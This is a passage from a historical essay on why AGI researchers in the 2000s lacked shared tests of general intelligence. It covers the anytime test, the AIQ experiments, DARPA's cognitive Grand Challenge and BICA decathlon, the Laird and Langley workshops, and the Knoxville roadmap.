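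Allowing only natural machines would rule out the ones in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which they agreed were unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of "natural." In 2010 Markus Müller tried ranking universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine using a short translation program. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody then has to choose the standard machine. The requirement may not exclude much, either. A rigged machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

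These proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often it does when someone chooses the machine in good faith. That is partly an empirical question, and by 2015 two groups had tried to turn the definition into a working test.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that sampling environments according to the formula would make a poor test. About 16 of the simplest environments would have some 95 percent of the weight, leaving 5 percent for all those where more interesting things could happen. Many simple environments would also waste time, such as one that always gives the same reward. An agent might score well by mastering trivial patterns, while "a genius who is not very adept at simple things would score badly."

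They changed the measure so that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random must average 0. A positive score therefore means the agent did better than chance. They also required that the agent always be able to affect its future rewards. Draughts would fail this requirement because in some positions every move loses. To make complexity calculable, they defined it as program length plus a penalty for slow responses, much as the C-Test does for its letter puzzles.

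They called their proposal an anytime test, because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. It adapts to the agent as follows:

1. The test starts with environments of the lowest complexity and allows one microsecond for each.
2. The agent acts in an environment it has not seen before until the time runs out.
3. The test records the agent's average reward and changes the complexity by half that proportion. At a complexity of 10, a reward of 0.4 raises it to 12 and a reward of −0.4 lowers it to 8.
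4. The test allows 50 percent more time for the next environment.
5. When the examiner stops the test, the score is the average of the rewards from all the environments.

A person can't do anything in a microsecond, so they would score 0 at first. But the time allowed grows quickly and reaches one second after about 35 environments, so the same test could suit both a fast program and a slow animal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compared the experience to playing a random collection of video games, starting with short, easy ones.

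They also tried to prevent cheating. An agent might fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the complexity only falls as far as negative rewards push it, and those rewards count towards the score. Another agent might try to protect its average by stopping after one lucky move, so the test gradually discounts recent rewards if an agent stops acting.

The 2010 paper gave expected results for a few types of agent, such as 0 for a random one, but no measurements. The first trials followed a year later. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) applied the idea to a program that learns from reward. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested people as well. The environments were very small, with three, six or nine states connected at random. Reward and punishment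 moved through the states along a fixed, randomly generated path.

People did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It is much more likely that the test left out most of what people are good at than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who were working on their own test, suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms particularly well.

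Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already mentioned another possible gap. They cited experiments in which young children and chimpanzees were about equally good at handling physical objects, but the children were far better at dealing with other individuals. A randomly generated environment is extremely unlikely to contain other intelligent beings. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested adding agents of similar ability to the environments, but that would have complicated the test and made its results harder to compare.

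### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They generated programs from random bits and used each program as an environment. A particular 3-bit program comes up about once in 8 draws and a particular 5-bit program about once in 32, so short programs automatically count for more. The score, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, is then a plain average:

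AIQ = (total reward in environment 1 + … + total reward in environment N) / N

This avoids searching for the shortest program for each environment. The C-Test's designers say they had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, such as "move right" and "increase this cell by one," as their reference machine. At each step, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. They added an instruction that produces a random symbol and discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score 0.

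They tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring what it observes |
| Q(0) | Learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
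| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own speed of learning |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation to AIXI |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs, every learning agent scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its complicated model takes a long time to learn. The ranking therefore depends on how much time the tester allows. The original definition avoided having to choose a length of time by limiting the total reward.

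AIQ could also detect gradual improvement within one design. MC-AIXI scored higher when it did more planning. A longer memory seemed to help only up to a point, but the margin of error was too large to be certain. Goertzel and Wigmore doubted in the same year that anyone could measure intermediate progress convincingly, yet AIQ did so for at least one kind of agent. But MC-AIXI was an approximation to the theory behind the measure, so the result is weak evidence that AIQ could track progress in a design such as OpenCog.

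Legg and Veness considered the choice of reference machine the most worrying potential problem. A machine resembling Lisp, a list-processing language, would favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good at logic. Small changes to BF, the reference machine they used, such as having 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, did not affect the overall results. But these changes left the basic character of the environments the same, so they could not show what would happen with a very different machine. Legg and Veness found it encouraging that the first machine they tried had worked, but acknowledged that it was only one data point.

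They thought the best complex machine would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge was as common in the test as in life, but such a machine would be far harder to build. The environments they used had little in common with life. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and many with about 30 symbols seemed "quite incomprehensible" to them.

### Why researchers did not adopt it

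The lack of objective criteria was partly a matter of timing. When AGI researchers held their first workshop in 2006, universal intelligence existed only in short papers, and there was no test based on it. The anytime test appeared in 2010 and the code for AIQ in 2011, so researchers had no such test to run during most of the period in which they complained about the lack of a measure.

The working versions also suited few of the projects. Although the measure was mathematically general, in practice it favoured systems that learned from reward. All the programs in these trials either did so or, like Random, served as a baseline for those that did. A team with a different kind of system would have had to connect it to a stream of meaningless symbols and rewards, where Cyc's million facts about everyday life and LIDA's resemblance to a human mind would have been useless.

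A team that did badly could also have blamed the reference machine, and after 2008 it could have cited a proof in support. Speech researchers could dispute NIST's choice of recordings too, but they wanted programs to transcribe speech, and the recordings were samples of it. Few people wanted an agent that was good at random BF programs for its own sake. Those scores would have mattered only if they predicted success at something else, as IQ scores predict success at school. The AIQ experiments compared the agents' scores with the ranking the researchers expected, which is a much weaker check.

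Parts of the idea have nevertheless become familiar. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, as in Legg and Hutter's environments, a player has to discover the goal by acting. The games' designers avoided having to choose a reference machine by using human ability as the standard, but universal intelligence was meant to work without a human standard.

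## Money, careers and the first attempts to agree on tests

Even if researchers had agreed on a goal and trusted a test, somebody would have had to build the test, run it every year and persuade others to enter. That work is expensive, and rivals benefit from it as much as the group that does it. Several AGI researchers said that they lacked money and people, and that other kinds of work were better for their careers. Most of the evidence for this explanation is their own testimony, and people who want funding have a motive to stress the lack of it.

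### What researchers said about their situation

Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of 2,000 people at an AI conference were interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He considered this progress, because five years earlier mainstream conferences had held no workshops on the subject. He also thought that many of the academics at the 2006 AGI workshop were more interested in general intelligence than they usually liked to admit to colleagues. If he was right, some people who could have helped build a test were keeping quiet about their interest in the subject.

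Benjamin Johnston, who had compared a published test to an exam handed out in advance, said the problem was reputation. A researcher who announced a problem far beyond the state of the art risked looking like a "kook." One who proposed a toy problem would seem to be thinking too small, even with a good argument that it was the necessary first step. A medium-sized problem would inevitably have gaps, and critics would attack it for not being general enough. Johnston thought theses, books and journal articles were better places for such proposals because they leave room to discuss limitations.

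He was explaining why members of the AGI mailing list seldom discussed their test problems. He believed that most serious groups had such problems, and wrote that academics had to evaluate their claims to be taken seriously. So his account explains a lack of shared tests better than a lack of testing. Each group had a reason to choose its own problem but little reason to invite the others to criticize it.

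Funders also favoured narrow work, according to Rohrer. A team that restricts its system to a few tasks and builds in knowledge about them can produce far more eye-catching results than a team that spends the same money on a broad range of tasks, and those results attract attention, "particularly from funding sources."

A panel of AGI researchers gave a longer list of obstacles, which a blogger summarised in *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* (2006). The panellists cited a lack of funding, too few researchers, and too much work on toy problems that did not convince investors. They also cited disagreement about what AI is, uncertainty about the goal, the lack of a common vocabulary, and the difficulty of testing a system step by step when its abilities emerge only from the whole. They evidently saw money as one problem among several, but this second-hand summary does not show how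 much weight they gave to each.

### DARPA looks for a cognitive Grand Challenge

DARPA's driverless vehicle races show how much a funder could achieve with a clear task. In the first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a desert course roughly 140 miles long. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a course of similar length. Everyone could see partial progress because it was measured as distance, and the teams could accept the result without agreeing about intelligence. Rohrer cited the races as proof that a well-defined challenge can mobilise a great deal of effort, and even more when it offers several million dollars in prize money.

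The agency wanted a similar contest for what it called cognitive systems, which would reason and learn. It had received many suggestions and chosen none of them, so it asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, to find out why. Bayer, Damianos and colleagues (2004), in *A Summary of Previous Grand Challenge Proposals for Cognitive Systems*, collected nearly 70 proposals, including a robot baby, an automated attorney, a machine that learns to play soccer and the Turing test itself. They compared them with six requirements:

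- The challenge should clearly demonstrate cognition, and nobody should be able to meet it by cheap tricks or sheer computing power.
- Success should be simple to measure.
- Testers should be able to divide the challenge into parts, and a failure should show what needs improvement.
- The goal should be ambitious but achievable within 10 to 20 years.
- The public should find it compelling.
- It should motivate researchers, preferably at a low cost of entry.

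MITRE sorted the proposals into 15 categories, none of which was strong on every requirement. Most did well as demonstrations of cognition, but they failed more often on measurement and on whether they could be divided into informative parts. Only three categories earned a clear plus for having a simple measure of success, and one of those was taking a test. Goals such as "Learn to Speak as Well as a Human" included no task for measuring the ability, and goals such as using AI to solve unemployment gave researchers no direction.

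DARPA held a workshop on the question in January 2005 and handed out MITRE's review. It then chose four challenges for further work. *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science*, by Bayer, Damianos and colleagues, lists them as a search engine for the real world, a test taker, a report generator and reading to learn. For a school-style challenge, MITRE planned a short textbook in simple English on a restricted subject, perhaps evolution or geology. It would have at least four chapters with problems to solve, and one or two existing systems would try it first. In August 2007, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* reported that DARPA had still not announced a cognitive Grand Challenge.

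DARPA was well funded in this general area. Its budget request, the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007), lists about $159 million for cognitive computing in fiscal year 2006 and $180 million in 2007. This money paid for projects such as software assistants for military commanders, programs that learn from experience, and robots that find their way over rough ground. The prizes for DARPA's next vehicle race, the Urban Challenge, came from the same budget.

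DARPA also paid the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the US government, to work on measurement. *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2018) describes how IDA developed a framework for measuring progress towards truly intelligent systems and used it to analyse existing designs. The systems IDA listed included Novamente, Goertzel's project. So a major funder knew about at least one AGI group and was looking for a way to judge such work.

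### The cognitive decathlon

The cognitive decathlon was the proposal that came closest to a working test. In the early 1990s, a researcher named Vere suggested a contest with many events, in which all-round systems would compete against each other on total score, without having to beat specialist programs in any event. Simpson and Twardy, in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, quote his aim of creating a "sociological environment in which work on integrated cognitive systems can prosper." Vere thus intended the contest partly to solve the problem of incentives.

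DARPA paid for detailed tests as part of its programme on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, or BICA. Eight teams spent the first phase designing systems based on research into the brain and human psychology. Another group designed the tests, which Mueller described in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008). The goal was to match a typical two-year-old child. A single system, with a robot body or a simulated one in a realistic virtual world, would have to perform all the tasks, using technology that researchers expected to have within five years.

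The decathlon had 23 tasks in six categories:

| Category | Tasks | Example | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4 | Decide whether two objects are the same when one has been turned | Recognition despite the change of angle |
| Search and navigation | 5 | Visit every target light in a room | All the lights found, by a route close to the shortest |
| Manual control and learning | 5 | Watch a remote-controlled device do a job, without seeing the operator's hands, then do the same job | The same goal, reached in a similar way |
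| Knowledge | 2 | Say whether a particular arrangement of objects appeared earlier in the same room | Better memory for objects studied longer |
| Language and concepts | 5 | Learn words from examples, from names of objects to verbs such as "chased" | Correct yes-or-no answers about new examples |
| Simple motor control | 2 | Reach for targets of different sizes | More time needed for small or distant targets, as in people |

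Mueller distinguished several ways a machine can match a person. The weakest is competence, which means doing the task at least as well as a person. Resemblance is stricter and requires the machine to show the same broad patterns of speed and error. The BICA tests would require competence at first and resemblance later.

The task with the lights shows why resemblance to people might matter. Finding the shortest route through many points is a famous problem in computer science, and a program that checks every route soon runs out of time as the number of points grows. People find routes only about 5 percent longer than the shortest, and the time they need rises roughly in proportion to the number of points. A system that showed the same pattern would probably be using something like the human method. The testers would first check whether the system reached all the lights, then compare its routes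 and times with people's.

Besides the decathlon, there would be complex "challenge scenarios" requiring many abilities at once, so that a collection of small special-purpose programs could not pass. A separate assessment would check whether the system worked internally like a brain. This requirement suited DARPA's programme but would have ruled out much of the AGI community, since neither Cyc nor AIXI was meant to resemble a brain.

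Simpson and Twardy thought the decathlon was the right idea but that its tasks were poorly chosen. They compared the 23 tasks with the ten broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which *A Definition of AGI* would use 17 years later. They judged that the tasks relied heavily on vision and long-term memory, and that the set needed more tests of reasoning about new problems, reading and writing, knowledge of numbers, and speed. They recommended at least two different tests for each broad ability, because a tester who meant to measure general knowledge might otherwise measure only vocabulary. When they presented this criticism at NIST's workshop on performance metrics in August 2008, there was no longer a programme that could use it.

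DARPA ended BICA after the design phase. *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (2007), the Kurzweil Library's summary of a newspaper report, dates the news to March of that year. Route Fifty wrote in August that the second phase was under way, but Mueller, who had worked on the project, confirmed that DARPA did not fund the later phases. Congress had cut the agency's request for cognitive computing in 2007 by $41 million, which may have contributed to the decision.

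Mueller (2010) announced in *The Cognitive Decathlon* that many of the tests were now available in PEBL, his software for running psychology experiments. His paper describing them, *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*, had 16 recorded citations more than a decade later. AGI groups could have tried the tests without a grant, but they had little reason to, because the tests had no sponsor, prize or yearly event.

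### The Laird and Langley workshops

Researchers organised the next attempt themselves. John Laird of the Soar project and Pat Langley of Arizona State University held two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in October 2008 and in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. The US Navy's research office paid for the Ann Arbor meeting. Goertzel attended, as did Christian Lebiere, who had helped devise the Newell test for theories of the mind.

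In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues summarised the first workshop. They called evaluation in the field weak and wrote that "shared evaluation procedures, testbeds, and infrastructure are missing." They thought that supplying these could attract researchers who were interested in human-level AI but found the field hard to break into. The lack of tests may therefore have contributed to the shortage of researchers, as well as resulting from it.

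Laird and colleagues also described what researchers usually tried to show about their systems:

- A system can do something associated with human-level intelligence, such as planning.
- A change to a system lets it solve more problems or behave better.
- One system does better than another.
- A system behaves like a person in some respect.

They considered the second probably the most common, since it was part of the normal work of improving a system. Comparisons with a rival were less common because they required two separately built systems applied to similar tasks. A team could therefore publish a steady series of results about its own design without any shared test.

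Even willing teams had trouble comparing cognitive architectures, because an architecture does nothing until somebody gives it knowledge. Its behaviour then depends on its fixed design, what programmers put in, and what it has learned. If one team spends a year writing rules about kitchens and another spends a week, the first team's system may cook better although its architecture is worse. One lesson from an earlier US Air Force comparison of four architectures on a few tasks in one domain was that controlling for knowledge supplied in advance is both important and difficult. Laird and colleagues concluded that comparing whole architectures by experiment was "currently infeasible."

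They suggested measuring both how well a system performs a new task and how much extra knowledge, training or engineering it needs to do so. A system that needs a day's instruction to move from chess to a variant of chess would then rate higher than one that needs a month of reprogramming, even if both eventually play equally well. They also wanted to know whether a system could take on a new task without a programmer who understood its internal workings, which most systems of the time could not do.

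These suggestions clarified what to measure, but the first workshop deliberately did not propose a test. Laird and colleagues left the choice of shared tasks to later meetings.

### The Knoxville roadmap

In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap for AGI. Adams and 11 colleagues, who published the results in 2012, came from IBM, several universities and small companies such as Novamente. They wrote that, apart from the many technical and theoretical challenges, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

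They wrote that because general intelligence in people is so varied, it is "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI. They thought researchers could still develop precise measures for particular abilities. For the field as a whole, they could agree only on a broad goal, and they chose Nilsson's employment test.

The roadmap had no agreed starting point either, because the projects assumed different initial systems. Adams and colleagues therefore drew a map based on child development. One direction followed Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's first movements to abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people, language and the tools of their culture. They also listed 14 areas of ability, including perception, memory, social interaction and planning, but deliberately left them unordered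 because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Those who built robots usually started with perception and movement, while those who used logic often started with language and inference.

The group then placed possible tests on the map. It called them scenarios, because each combined an environment with a set of tasks. The article counts seven, apparently including Nilsson's test as the final destination. These are the other six:

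| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn a wide range of games, some of them new to its developers |
| Preschool | Play, build, talk and solve problems like a young child, as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and take the same assessments as children |
| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
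| School | Attend a real high school class through a virtual character and make academic progress |
| Coffee | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee to the householder's taste |

The video-game scenario came closest to a test that researchers could have run at the time. The system would receive only the picture and sound that a human player gets, and it would act only through the game controller. The organisers would convert the game's normal score into a signal of pleasure or pain, and the system would have to discover by experiment what the controls did and how to score higher. The organisers would record its scores and how long it took to learn each game.

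The games could range from very simple ones to three-dimensional adventures. The group thought that even Pong, in which a player moves a bat to return a ball, might be too hard at first, and was prepared to develop something simpler so that early systems had a chance to score above zero. Keeping some games secret would make it harder to write a program for each one. The test would also be easy for the public to understand, and a community of testers could publish results online, as the computer industry already did for the speed of its machines.

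But video games left out much of what people do, so Adams and colleagues wanted a few dozen related tasks that covered all 14 areas. For example, the preschool scenario could include a standard test from child psychology, in which Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. A child or machine that understands other minds will know that Sam expects to find the ball in the red box.

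The group suggested a rough way to interpret the results. A system that did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the areas of ability, in several scenarios, would have made interesting progress. At 50 percent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent the builders could say they were almost there. These percentages do not measure the remaining distance to AGI, because the last areas might be far harder than the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the roadmap offered no rigorous way to assess that distance.

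They also decided against organising a contest. Any contest has to decide which tasks matter most or come first, and those choices would appeal to some researchers but make it irrelevant to others. They preferred that many groups work on the same scenarios, with or without a judge. This allowed for differences within the field but offered no prize or entry deadline.

The scenarios did not become a shared test for AGI groups. The article ended by asking others to refine the list of abilities and create the tasks and scoring rules, so a group adopting a scenario would first have had to finish designing it. Later, better-funded projects did test whether systems could learn unfamiliar games. Washington State University's *IQ test for artificial intelligence systems* describes a DARPA grant of just over $1 million to test how well systems adapt to new environments, including video games such as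 ViZDoom. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, also resemble the Knoxville scenario. These similarities do not show that either project took its idea from the roadmap.

### Who pays for evaluation now

By 2025 and 2026, general AI systems were commercial products, and many people had a reason to test them. Companies such as OpenAI evaluated their own models, partly to show customers and investors how they compared with rivals. OpenAI could afford to have experienced engineers review the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Other organisations, including the ARC Prize Foundation, Epoch AI and METR, also ran or analysed tests. The 2025 ARC contest drew about eleven times as many teams as the first AGI conference had attendees.

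Shane Legg's career shows the change. In 2007 he and Hutter complained that hardly anyone studied tests of machine intelligence. He now works at Google DeepMind, where Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), including Legg, have proposed a framework that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, and a procedure for testing systems on them. A company that is trying to build AGI now pays some of its researchers to work out how to measure it. The company also has a stake in the results, so Rohrer's worry that researchers would favour benchmarks on which their own systems did well applies on a larger scale.

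Testing each system also takes much less work now. A tester can send the same written question to every leading language model and compare the answers the same day. In 2008, a tester would have had to supply Soar with knowledge for the task and connect NARS to it in some other way. More money would have paid for that work, but people would still have argued about how much of the result was due to the programmers.

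The experience of the 2000s suggests that money would have helped with part of the problem. If DARPA had continued BICA, several teams would probably have taken the decathlon, and researchers would have had comparable scores on tests of a toddler's skills by the early 2010s. A prize and a permanent staff might have produced comparable scores for the video-game scenario. Either would have been an improvement on each group testing its own system.

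DARPA had a large budget, a successful model in its vehicle races and nearly 70 proposals, but it still did not find a cognitive challenge that met all its requirements. Ideas were easy to collect. A call on the website Innocentive, *Ideas for Annual Computational Cognition Competition*, offered only $8,500 for suggestions for a yearly contest and received 63. It was much harder to find a task that was simple to score, required general intelligence and mattered to researchers with different aims. This difficulty remains even though money is no longer short. Snyder and colleagues still write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.
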